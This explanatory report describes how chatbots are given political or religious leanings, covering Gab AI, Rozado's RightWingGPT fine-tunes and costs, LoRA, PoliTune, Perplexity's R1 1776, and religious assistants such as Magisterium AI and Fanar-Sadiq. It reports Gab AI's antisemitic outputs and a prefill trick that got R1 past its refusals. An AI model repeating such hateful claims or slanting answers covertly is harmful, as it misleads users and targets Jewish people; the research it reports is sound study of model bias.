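Gab AI has had an account on X since January 2024, but users could not get it to answer their posts until July 2025. On 12 July, four days after Grok's antisemitic outburst, Gab invited them to tag the account for a reply written by the model. The timing suited Torba, who had called Grok's messages "glorious", according to the Antisemitism Research Center, and was promoting Gab AI as the uncensored alternative. He also said that "the vast majority of people believe whatever the AI model tells them is true".

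Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which monitors antisemitism online, found that users on X tagged Gab AI in over 92,000 posts within a few weeks. The account answered 62% of them, posting more than 56,000 replies. These were displayed over 9 million times, or about 160 times each on average, though people may not have read every reply displayed to them. Over a longer period, from March 2025, users tagged Grok in more than 44 million posts, some 480 times as many. That gap is not surprising, because Grok is built into X and Gab AI is only an account there. Even so, 56,000 replies in a few weeks is a lot for a chatbot from a small network, and many of the people who saw them would never have visited Gab.

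About a quarter of Gab AI's posts were about antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, the topics that Blue Square Alliance Against Hate tracks. "Israel" was the third most common word in the account's top responses, "Epstein" the sixth and "Jewish" the eleventh. These counts are limited evidence of the chatbot's own leanings because users chose most of the subjects. Gab also influenced the choice by having the account ask people for their favourite conspiracy theory or something in history they doubted.

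Gab AI's replies are better evidence. It disputed the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and endorsed the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. In a post of 23 July 2025, quoted by the Antisemitism Research Center, it accused American politicians of dual loyalty to Israel and called this "just observable fact". A model with ordinary post-training would usually attribute such a claim to the people who make it, but Gab AI stated it as fact. One would expect this from instructions that set out beliefs, but also from training on posts by people who hold them.

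In *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars*, a New York Times article of 4 November, Myers and Thompson (2025) treated Arya and a second chatbot, Enoch, as products made for right-wing customers. They reported that the chatbots' makers had designed them to give answers favourable to Christian nationalism, the belief that a country's government and identity should be Christian. The chatbots also described protests as political violence while playing down the actions of violent right-wing groups. This slant is harder to notice than Holocaust denial because it lies in which events the chatbots call violence, and a user who asked about only one event would have no other answer to compare.

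Enoch belongs to Mike Adams, who runs the alternative-health website Natural News. Which model Adams started from and what he added seem no better established than they are for Arya, so Enoch is of limited use as a comparison.

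## RightWingGPT: a political fine-tune for under $300

In February 2023 David Rozado, a data scientist in New Zealand, described how he had made RightWingGPT by training one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to give conservative answers. He listed the number of training examples, where they came from and the cost. Gab, by contrast, has never made clear whether it trained Arya or only gave it instructions.

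*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, describes how Rozado first put the questions from 15 political orientation tests to the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Fourteen of the tests rated its answers left-leaning and one rated them moderate. Rozado then set out to build a right-leaning chatbot.

*RightWingGPT* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Rozado's specification for the chatbot. It was meant to support the traditional family and Christian morality, low taxes and free markets, a bigger defence budget, and patriotism. It was also meant to accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism. Rozado chose these views using a chart with an economic and a social axis. ChatGPT sat in the left-libertarian quarter, and he wanted its mirror image across the diagonal, in the opposite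 quarter. Because the views were chosen to oppose ChatGPT's, a real conservative might well reject some of them.

### The training examples

Rozado wrote and selected the first examples by hand. In his February post, quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, he counted 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests and 489 longer answers to open questions. In his report a month later, he put the number of longer answers at 224 and did not explain the difference. He took some of the content from views common among Republican voters and some from conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton.

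Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then rephrased the questions and answers until there were 5,282 pairs, about six for each of the 843 originals in the February count. The new pairs expressed the same opinions in different words, which makes it harder for the model to do well in training by memorising particular sentences.

### What fine-tuning rewards

Rozado used supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of the desired answer. Suppose one example is the question "Should taxes on the wealthy rise?" followed by "No. Higher taxes discourage investment." The model reads the question and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The training program notes the probability of "No", the token that the example actually contains. It then adds "No" to the text, notes the probability of the next token in the example, and continues to the end of the answer.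 From these probabilities it calculates a penalty, called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight in the model would reduce L, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this with other examples. In practice, it handles examples in batches and usually goes through the whole set several times.

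Suppose the model at first gives "No" a probability of 4%. With natural logarithms, that token adds 3.2 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 78%, the token adds only 0.25. A token that already had a 90% probability, such as "taxes" after "Higher", adds about 0.1 from the start, so raising its probability further would barely reduce the loss. Training therefore mostly affects the words where a conservative answer differs from what the model would have written. A few thousand examples can be enough because the model already has its grammar and general knowledge, and the examples mainly have to change which answer it is most likely to give.

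The formula rewards the model only for making the example answers probable. It has no term for truth, so training on a false claim about the climate makes the model more likely to repeat it, just as it would with a true claim. The formula does not penalise a model for opposing a tax in one answer and supporting it in another, unless the examples happen to cover both questions. Narrow training can also have unintended effects on subjects far from the examples.

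### What the $300 bought

The price of a training run is easy to work out:

cost = examples × tokens per example × passes × price per token

A price list from 2023, OpenAI's *Language models*, gives $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for training Davinci, the most powerful GPT-3 model. A forum post, *How many Epochs for fine-tunes?*, quotes OpenAI's documentation for the default number of passes, which was four. Rozado's own setting and the average length of his examples are harder to establish. If he kept the default and a pair averaged 100 tokens, or about 75 words, one run cost

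5,282 × 100 × 4 × $0.00003 ≈ $63

A single run would have cost about $190 at 300 tokens per pair, and would have passed $300 only above roughly 470 tokens per pair. Rozado's figure of under $300 covers trials, training and testing together, so he probably used fairly short examples and could afford a few attempts. Testing added little, since a 60-item questionnaire cost about a dollar at 150 tokens per item and $0.12 per 1,000 tokens for using the finished model.

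The $300 covered only computing, and OpenAI had already paid for the pretraining. If Rozado spent ten minutes on each of the 843 original answers, he put in about 140 hours of skilled work, worth far more than $300. An organisation that already had suitable texts, such as a magazine or a church, would have less writing to do.

### The results, and why the public never got to use it

Rozado gave the finished model political orientation tests he had not used in training, and it consistently scored right of centre. He also let selected people talk to it in a private demonstration, and all of them agreed that it leaned right.

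These results show that the training worked, but not how much it changed the model, because Rozado compared RightWingGPT with ChatGPT rather than with Davinci before the training. According to its price list, OpenAI offered fine-tuning only for its base (pretrained) models, so Davinci had probably never had a chatbot's political habits. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) reports that base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored near the centre, with results that were hard to tell from random answers. RightWingGPT probably shows how easily a model without settled opinions can acquire some, which is a smaller feat than reversing the opinions of a finished chatbot.

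The new tests were also less challenging than they sound, because political questionnaires cover mostly the same subjects, such as taxes, abortion, crime and the military. A model trained on the questions from 11 of them has already been trained on subjects that appear in a twelfth, even if the wording is new.

The New York Times tried the model in March 2023. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*, the model praised free-market capitalism and downplayed the consequences of climate change. When the newspaper pressed it on sensitive topics or right-wing conspiracy theories, it repeated misinformation. It was also much less likely than ChatGPT to acknowledge systemic racism.

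Rozado never opened RightWingGPT to the public because he could not afford to host it, but he invited researchers to contact him. OpenAI charged six times as much for a fine-tuned Davinci as for the ready-made version, and sixty times as much as for gpt-3.5-turbo, the cheap chat model of the time. At 500 tokens per exchange, 10,000 exchanges a day would have cost $600, twice the budget of the whole experiment. Rozado had meant the model as a warning. He told the Times that customised chatbots could become "information bubbles on steroids", and that political groups and companies could easily shape AI to suit their own agendas. RightWingGPT could not have stayed on OpenAI's servers for long, since fine-tuned versions of the original Davinci stopped working on 4 January 2024, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

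### Left, right and depolarizing

Rozado built his next models on gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had already post-trained. This was closer to the situation of a company that builds on a finished chatbot. Most of the 24 chat models in his 2024 study, GPT-3.5 among them, scored left of centre on most tests, so making a right-leaning version meant overcoming an existing lean. He made three versions, training each with two passes through the examples.

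| Model | Main sources of text | Excerpts | Tokens | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million | $122 |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million | $109 |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million | $274 |

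Each estimate is the number of training tokens multiplied by two passes and by $0.008 per 1,000 tokens, the price in OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. Training the second RightWingGPT at Davinci's price would have cost about $408. The new price let Rozado use far more text for similar money. Some of the training examples for all three models were generated by gpt-3.5-turbo.

On the tests, RightWingGPT moved to the right and LeftWingGPT to the left by a similar amount, while DepolarizingGPT ended up near the centre. Rozado points out that a model can score near the centre either because it gives moderate answers on most subjects, which he believes is true of DepolarizingGPT, or because its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out, as those of the base models seemed to do. This time the public could try all three models on a website.

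The second RightWingGPT is better evidence than the first that an operator can reverse the political lean of a supplier's model. The supplier had already post-trained the model it was built on, and about $110 of further training was enough to override that model's lean, at least on questionnaires.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight in a model. That takes a lot of memory because the training program has to store extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less memory, is now common for open-weight models.

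Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is as large as W, so it can alter every entry, but the program trains only the numbers in A and B:

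(4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072

That is less than 1% of the original. The number 16 is the rank, which means the model can learn 16 independent patterns of adjustment to this matrix, each with its own strength, but cannot alter each of the 16.8 million entries freely. Training normally begins with B full of zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The loss can be the same as in full fine-tuning.

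A model with about 7 billion weights might have 32 layers. Adapting two matrices of this size in each layer means training 8.4 million numbers, which fit in a file of about 17 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model itself. An operator can keep a conservative adapter and a progressive one for the same model and load whichever a customer wants. As long as the operator hasn't merged A and B into W, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The political lean is then as easy to remove as a system prompt, even though it is in the weights.

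Researchers at Brown University used similar small adjustments, called parameter-efficient fine-tuning, to make left- and right-leaning versions of the open-weight models Llama and Mistral. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) explains that each training question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and that the model learned to favour one and avoid the other. Rozado did not give his model any answers to avoid.

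The project's paper, *PoliTune* (2024), includes the instructions used to produce the data. The researchers told a larger model, Llama 3 70B, that it was "an assistant who supports the American Republican party", gave it existing conservative posts, and had it write a question that each post could answer. It then wrote an opposing answer in line with the Democratic party's views. Like Rozado, they used a model without a conservative fine-tune to help produce conservative training data. A well-written prompt could presumably have gotten a general model to express many of the same opinions, but fine-tuning made them the default.

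Operators who want to train a model increasingly need one with open weights. OpenAI has closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers, but LoRA is still available to anyone using open models, according to the software company Tessl (2026).

### R1 1776

Perplexity, the supplier behind Truth Search AI, has used further training to remove a lean that another company put into its model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the original model, R1, which has open weights and reasons in writing before it answers. When asked about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, R1 often refused to answer or repeated the government's position. On 18 February 2025, Perplexity released a retrained version, also with open weights, as R1 1776, presumably named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

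According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 censored topics, then built a classifier that recognises questions about them in several languages. Perplexity ran the classifier on its users' questions and kept the high-confidence matches from users who had given explicit permission. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reports that this produced 40,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity also gathered factual answers to the questions.

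Making R1 1776 was a much larger job than Rozado's. The model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.3 terabytes before any training begins, so no individual could have retrained it for $300.

eWeek describes an example of the change. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia, R1 avoided the financial question and reinforced China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis, in which China might retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, reports a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human annotators and language models judged how often an answer was evasive or overly sanitised. Perplexity also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks and found the new model on a par with the original.

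Outside researchers confirmed that the refusals were gone but found that removing them may have reduced accuracy. *R1dacted* (2025) put 10,030 questions that R1 had censored to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, and it refused none of them. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer about 98% of them without retraining, by starting its reasoning with the phrase "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. Much of the information that R1 withheld must therefore have already been in the model.

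They then took 600 of the questions and had two OpenAI models pick the more accurate answer from each pair. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen Square and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08, and GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. This evidence is limited because the judges were language models and they compared answers rather than counting errors. Still, the result fits the training objective. Training on thousands of full, confident answers teaches a model to give such answers even when it has little information about a person, a problem Perplexity's mathematics benchmarks could not have detected.

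Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. Meta built the original model, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek fine-tuned it for reasoning, and Perplexity then retrained the result. The researchers' program searches for refused topics instead of using a fixed list of questions. It writes the start of the model's reply, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and collects the topics that the model adds. It then has the model write six requests about each new topic and submits them to the model. If the model refuses half or more, the program records the topic as refused and can use it to search for others.

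The 70-billion-weight model resisted censorship at full precision, but a compressed copy again refused subjects that are censored in China. The copy stored each weight in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which halves the memory needed but rounds the numbers. Perplexity had earlier measured the model as free of political censorship, but only with a fixed set of test questions. The findings do not conflict with those of *R1dacted*, which concern the much larger model.

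Rounding may have undone part of the retraining. In a hypothetical example, if Perplexity moved a weight from 0.0500 in DeepSeek's model to 0.0503, a compressed copy that rounds to the nearest 0.001 would store 0.050 either way. Perplexity's actual changes may have been larger. Operators often compress models to save money, and few would think to repeat a political test afterwards.

### How far the changes reached

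Rozado's best evidence on breadth comes from *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a later study of 28 models, including a left-wing and a right-wing fine-tune. It used three political orientation tests and three measures based on free writing. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 short texts about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists. GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, rated the political slant of the recommendations and the warmth of the texts about people. Rozado also counted two-word phrases that one party uses much more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" for Republicans. The same count, applied to a million news articles, agreed well with published ratings of the outlets' bias (a correlation of 0.80).

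The right-wing model gave mostly right-leaning recommendations, and its treatment of public figures matched its intended politics. But its vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of Republicans, while the left-wing model used many more Democratic phrases. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, but calls this speculative. Fine-tuning may also have changed the model's positions more than its wording. Still, all 20 ordinary chat models in the study sounded more like Democrats, so even a slight Republican tilt differed from what users normally got.

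This goes well beyond a questionnaire, but it isn't a full test of breadth. A full test would need subjects absent from the training data, and Rozado's magazines and books covered most of American politics. Perplexity's fixed set of examples had a similar limit. The search by Rager and colleagues comes closer to a full test because it can find topics that nobody thought to list.

In his 2024 study, Rozado partly tested consistency by giving each test ten times, with randomly chosen neutral introductions and endings. The ordinary chat models' scores typically varied by about 7%. But the statements stayed the same, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads could still have seemed consistent. The negations and reversals that Ceron and colleagues used would have revealed this tendency.

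Fine-tuning gives a chatbot a more persistent political lean than a source filter or a system prompt does. Rozado's models kept their lean when the test prompts contained nothing political except the question. A trained change can still fade when someone alters the model for other reasons, as happened with the compressed version of R1 1776. Neither Rozado nor Perplexity reported adding a system prompt with the opposite politics to see whether it would override the training.

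These studies tested conduct least. The work on R1 1776 dealt mainly with refusals, which are a form of conduct. Rozado's model-written texts about public figures also show how a model treats people when nobody has asked for its opinion of them. But he did not compare the effort a model put into speeches for opposing sides, or test how it would spend a budget. In 2025 he warned that political bias could influence what AI agents do in the world, but all four of his measures were of what models write.

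## Religious assistants: scripture and doctrine added to general models

Religious assistants are chatbots that answer questions about faith, and often about daily life, from the standpoint of one religion. Most of their makers start from a general model, as Gab seems to have done. Unlike Gab and Trump Media, they also have a body of texts that their users already accept as authoritative. Demand can be high. When Raihan Khan, a 20-year-old student in Kolkata, announced QuranGPT on the first night of Ramadan in 2023, so many people tried it that it had crashed by the time he woke up, according to Scientific American.

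### Who supplies the model and who supplies the doctrine

TrueCatholic AI relies entirely on a system prompt of more than 2,700 lines, which its makers call a charter. It covers doctrine, moral theology, pastoral care and ways to resist users who try to argue the model out of its instructions. According to TrueCatholic AI's *Unapologetically Catholic*, the charter works with any large language model. The makers complain that general chatbots give a lecture on comparative religion when asked whether the Eucharist is really the Body of Christ. They put 50 questions to five models. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, with a grade of F and 39 violations of their standards, but with the charter loaded it got an A, with no violations and 49 perfect scores.

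The same people wrote the charter and the test, as they acknowledge, so the grades are weak evidence that the answers are sound Catholic teaching. The grades are better evidence that the charter's effect ends when it is removed, because Haiku then goes straight back to an F. The makers say Catholic clergy have reviewed the charter, but also describe it as still under pastoral review, so the church has apparently not approved it.

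Gloo, a Colorado company that sells technology to churches, lets customers supply the doctrine for their chatbots. Its chief AI officer, Steele Billings, explained the method in Christianity Today's *Should We Bring AI into the Church?* (2025). When a church signs up, Gloo's software copies the statement of faith from the church's website, and the chatbot gives answers that agree with it. A Baptist church and a Lutheran church could therefore get opposite answers on whether to baptise infants. Most organisations using Gloo are Protestant, but Billings said a Muslim one would be welcome. Gloo also invites denominations and individual creators to build chat services on their own content and theology.

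It is unclear which language model Gloo uses. The company calls its system the Kingdom-Aligned Large Language Model, but Brad Hill, its chief solutions officer, described the work to Christianity Today as "a values-aligned layer over top of the existing tools". Billings said that Gloo starts with Microsoft's Responsible AI and adds its own standards and training data from Christian sources. However, Responsible AI is Microsoft's name for a set of principles and safety tools, not a language model.

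Magisterium AI is named after the Catholic Church's teaching authority, but it belongs to Longbeard, a private company founded by the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders. It combines a general model with a system prompt and retrieval from a library of Catholic texts. In a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*What is Catholic AI?*), Sanders listed the models Longbeard had tried since opening the service in July 2023. Longbeard began with OpenAI's models, then tested Google's PaLM and dropped it because it refused to answer some questions about church teaching. It then tried Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. By the time of the interview, it was using an open model Sanders called "OSS", presumably OpenAI's gpt-oss.

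The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, who follows AI closely and had tried Magisterium AI, had guessed that it ran on GPT-5. Six months later, Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* reported that it relied on "existing Gemini and GPT models". The two accounts are compatible if Forbes counted gpt-oss as a GPT model and Longbeard had gone back to Gemini for some tasks. Sanders said he would switch again "in a heartbeat" if another model did better on Longbeard's tests.

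Other products build on Magisterium AI in turn. The prayer app Hallow offers it as a feature, according to Hallow's *Magisterium AI FAQ*. A question typed into Hallow may therefore pass through software from three companies.

Longbeard decides what goes into the library. According to The Religious Marketplace (2025), a personal blog, two priests and several other people help choose the documents, and users can suggest additions. Sanders recalls about 600 documents at the launch, and Forbes reported more than 32,000 in May 2026. Early publicity stressed the narrow selection. Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine* reported that the program drew only on official church documents, and quoted a priest who said that it therefore "avoids the pitfalls of the use of AI". By April 2024, however, the library held more than 5,700 official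 documents and over 2,300 works of Catholic theology and philosophy, according to USCCB's *Catholic chat bot*. More than a quarter of the library was therefore by theologians and philosophers, whose opinions do not bind Catholics.

Sanders describes the app as using retrieval, which leaves the underlying model's earlier training in place. Press reports, however, often treat the library as the model's only training material. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) describes the 27,000 documents the library then held as the only sources in the language model.

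### A question about women deacons

Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching* describes how Magisterium AI answered when a columnist tested it by asking three times, "What does the Catholic Church teach about women deacons?" Deacons are ordained ministers who rank below priests, and the church currently ordains only men.

Magisterium AI stores its library in what its app-store page calls a vector database. In a typical system of this kind, a program cuts each document into passages and converts every passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and scores each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

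sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a passage. A score near 1 means the question and the passage are about nearly the same thing. The model receives the highest-scoring passages along with the question.

This formula doesn't account for a text's authority. A journal article devoted to women deacons might score 0.9, while a church document that gives them one paragraph might score 0.7, although Catholics owe far more deference to the document. A developer can correct for this by giving official texts extra weight, and Longbeard may do so. Even so, the answers the columnist received cited two recent articles from a conservative academic journal.

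The first problem was Magisterium AI's claim, stated as fact, that deacons, like priests and bishops, represent Christ as head of the church. According to the columnist, the church describes deacons as representing Christ the servant. The difference matters because, if deacons shared the priests' role, the arguments against women priests would also apply to women deacons. The columnist calls the tool's analysis "incorrect, or at least contested", so some theologians might defend it.

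The second problem is that Magisterium AI relied on two journal articles to conclude that the church "definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons". Journal articles cannot make a teaching definitive, whoever is right about the theology. The columnist replied that the Synod on Synodality, a worldwide church consultation, had treated the question as open.

With retrieval, an assistant can quote a church document, such as canon law, and link to it so that readers can check the wording in seconds. But the underlying model still determines how much weight to give an article against a synod document, whether the answer says "definitively teaches" or "has so far taught", whether it mentions a disagreement, and what tone it takes. No canon specifies, for example, whether a reply to a woman who feels called to ordained ministry should begin with the rule on ordination or acknowledge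 her situation first.

Longbeard has tried to supply some of that pastoral judgment through the documents in its library. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that users soon began describing their own lives and asking what the church would say to them, questions the system was not equipped to answer from its original 600 documents. Longbeard therefore added large numbers of papal homilies and public addresses, in which popes apply doctrine to ordinary circumstances. Sanders says this made a huge difference, though he gave no figures.

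In *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, the theologian Kenny Ang (2025) discusses an answer in which the contributions of the added doctrine and the underlying model are easy to tell apart. The question was who has the power to ordain. Canon 1012 reserves it to bishops, but in three decrees between 1400 and 1489 popes allowed abbots who were only priests to ordain monks. Magisterium AI cited the canon correctly, then attributed the exceptions to the needs of monastic communities without citing a source. Ang considered this explanation reasonable. It most likely came from the underlying model's training, but a reader could not tell this from the wording, which was equally confident throughout.

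Ang put the same question to ChatGPT, which answered that such ordinations would be invalid, though the church has never declared this. Magisterium AI also did better on whether all religions lead to God. The two gave comparable answers on the death penalty, although Magisterium AI's was better organised. These tests, from early 2025, consist of three questions judged by one theologian, who thanks Sanders for access to confidential Longbeard documents. They suggest that the library helps most with obscure points of church law and history, and less with subjects that Catholics have debated at length on the open internet.

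### Verses, alms and inheritance

Fanar-Sadiq, a Muslim assistant in Arabic and English, handles some questions entirely without its language model. The Qatar Computing Research Institute built it as part of Fanar, a family of Arabic-centred AI models. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fanar-Sadiq* that requests for a verse, a legal opinion and a calculation can each go wrong in a different way, so the system treats them separately.

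A small classifier first checks whether a question concerns Islam. A language model then assigns it to one of nine types. If the user wants a particular verse of the Quran, the system looks it up and returns the exact text, so the model cannot misquote it. For a question of Islamic law, the system retrieves documents, and the model writes an answer that cites each piece of evidence. Ordinary software calculates prayer times, zakat (obligatory alms), and shares of an estate.

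A calculator is useful for inheritance questions. Under Sunni rules, the husband of a woman who dies childless receives half her estate, and her two full sisters, if they are the only other heirs, receive two-thirds. These shares add up to 7/6 of the estate, so the law reduces them in proportion, to 3/7 and 4/7. A program applies this rule the same way every time, while a language model may get the fractions wrong. Where schools of law disagree, Fanar-Sadiq shows the alternative distributions side by side. Magisterium AI's answer on deacons, by contrast, presented one side of a dispute as settled.

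Abbas and colleagues compared the system with the 27-billion-weight Fanar model by itself and with leading general models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Subject | Fanar alone | Fanar-Sadiq | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicFaithQA | Short factual answers | 48.2 | 65.4 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| FatwaQA | Legal and financial opinions | 44.5 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
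| PalmX | Islamic culture | 72.5 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| IslamTrust | Ethics | 83.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| QIAS | Inheritance | 63.5 | 72.2 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Average | | 62.4 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

The added tools and documents raised Fanar's average score by 14 points, a large gain given that they did not change the model's weights. The biggest improvements came on the two tests where models write their own answers and can most easily invent facts or sources. On IslamicFaithQA, which is designed to expose such inventions, Fanar-Sadiq beat Gemini 3 Pro by almost nine points but still got about a third of the questions wrong or left them unanswered.

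Fanar-Sadiq did worst relative to the general models on inheritance, even though it has a calculator for that subject. Abbas and colleagues suggest that it often computes the right shares but then picks the wrong multiple-choice option. If so, the result understates how useful the calculator is to someone dividing an actual estate. Without the inheritance test, Fanar-Sadiq averages 77.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 75.9%. With or without it, a leading general model answers a Muslim's questions about Islam about as accurately as a specialised system, although perhaps without citations to check.

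The sorting step is another weak point. The first classifier identified 92% of the Islamic questions in its test, and the second stage chose the right type 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, about one Islamic question in six is sorted wrongly. Some of these mistakes are harmless, but an inheritance question misclassified as a request for a legal opinion never reaches the calculator. Abbas and colleagues also want to improve the checking of quotations from hadith, the reports of Muhammad's words and deeds. They say that the system cannot replace a qualified scholar.

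An older comparison, *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), was less favourable to Fanar. It tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, against the Muslim assistant Ansari AI and an earlier version of Fanar with 9 billion weights. ChatGPT had the highest average scores for Islamic accuracy (3.93) and citation (3.38). Ansari AI was close behind, and Fanar scored lower even though it already had an Islamic retrieval system. The researchers attribute the gap to Fanar's small size and its limit of 4,096 tokens of text at a time, which leaves little room for retrieved documents.

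### How general models handle faith

The makers of these assistants want accuracy about religion, but they also object that general models leave religion out unless someone asks about it. Gloo has built a benchmark to measure this, which Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. Its 807 questions cover health, money, relationships, character, happiness, meaning and faith. Twenty general models answered them without retrieval, and other language models, acting as expert judges, scored the answers.

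The judges gave the models an average of 78 out of 100 on criteria based on a general account of human wellbeing, and 61 on criteria based on a Christian account. The drop was 5 points for health and 31 for faith. The models lost marks under the Christian criteria because they left out subjects such as repentance, vocation and trust in God, not because they got more facts wrong.

One sample question came from a person struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model suggested keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and allowing time, and described forgiveness as good for the person who forgives. The judges preferred an answer that quoted the Letter to the Ephesians and suggested prayer and a talk with a pastor, although the question did not indicate that the writer was Christian. The preferred answer would suit many members of Gloo's client churches but might annoy a Hindu or an atheist.

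Some decline was therefore almost inevitable. General answers will lose marks under any standard that rewards the language of one tradition, and a Muslim or Marxist version of the benchmark would probably produce a drop as well. Skytland and colleagues advise readers to treat the scores as relative. The lead researchers also work for Gloo, which sells a remedy for the problem they measured. Their most useful finding may be that models can write in a Christian way when asked, but don't by default. A system prompt could close much of the gap, as the results with the TrueCatholic charter also suggest.

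Academic research gives the complaint some independent support. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports on three studies by a group of universities, which found that Americans expected answers to moral questions to mention religion and that AI systems tended to leave it out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) offers a benchmark for these omissions in advice on everyday ethical decisions.

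General models also treat religions unequally. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested how 20 models respond to people thinking of converting, across 14 religious categories. Every model favoured some conversions over others, and the pattern held when the researchers reworded the questions and repeated the tests. The pair of religions explained 30.2% of the variation and the model explained 14.8%. The combination of the two explained a further 21.1%, so different models favour different religions.

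This matters for Magisterium AI, which Sanders, himself a convert, built partly for people curious about Catholicism. Longbeard has changed the assistant's underlying model several times. Each change may have altered how warmly it responded to a Protestant or a Hindu thinking of becoming Catholic, unless the prompt and the library overrode the model's tendency. Longbeard has its own tests of fidelity to church teaching, but an answer can be faithful to doctrine and still be warmer to one inquirer than to another.

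### Training a model for the purpose

*Fanar* (2025) describes two models that researchers in Qatar both trained on nearly a trillion tokens of Arabic, English and computer code, far more than a thin layer of customization. They trained one, with 7 billion weights, from scratch. They built the other by continuing the pretraining of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

The researchers give the amount of text but not the bill, which a standard rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token:

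6 × (9 × 10⁹ weights) × (10¹² tokens) = 5.4 × 10²² calculations

An Nvidia H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ of these per second in practice, so the job needs about 37,500 chip-hours, which would cost between $75,000 and $113,000 at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. The 7-billion-weight model would have cost slightly less. The institute's total spending must have been much higher, because it also had to pay researchers, collect and clean the text, run experiments and do the post-training. The computing alone would have cost hundreds of times as much as Rozado's political fine-tunes, but a tiny fraction of the estimate for Grok 4.

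Most of this training focused on Arabic and regional culture rather than Islam itself. In *Fanar 2.0* (2026), Fanar-Sadiq is still a separate component alongside the general model. In tests, the newer Fanar model answered far fewer questions correctly without Fanar-Sadiq's tools and documents, which shows why the institute kept the component.

Longbeard wants to train Catholic doctrine into a model's weights. Sanders says fine-tuning an existing model worked badly for Catholic teaching because the results did not hold up on unusual questions. He also argues that a model pretrained by another company can never be fully aligned with the church. Longbeard is therefore training its own model, Ephrem, from scratch. The second version has 3 billion weights and, according to Sanders, scored 50% better than the next comparable model on Longbeard's own fidelity tests. He has not disclosed the cost,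 but says training on a small, carefully filtered set of texts keeps it down.

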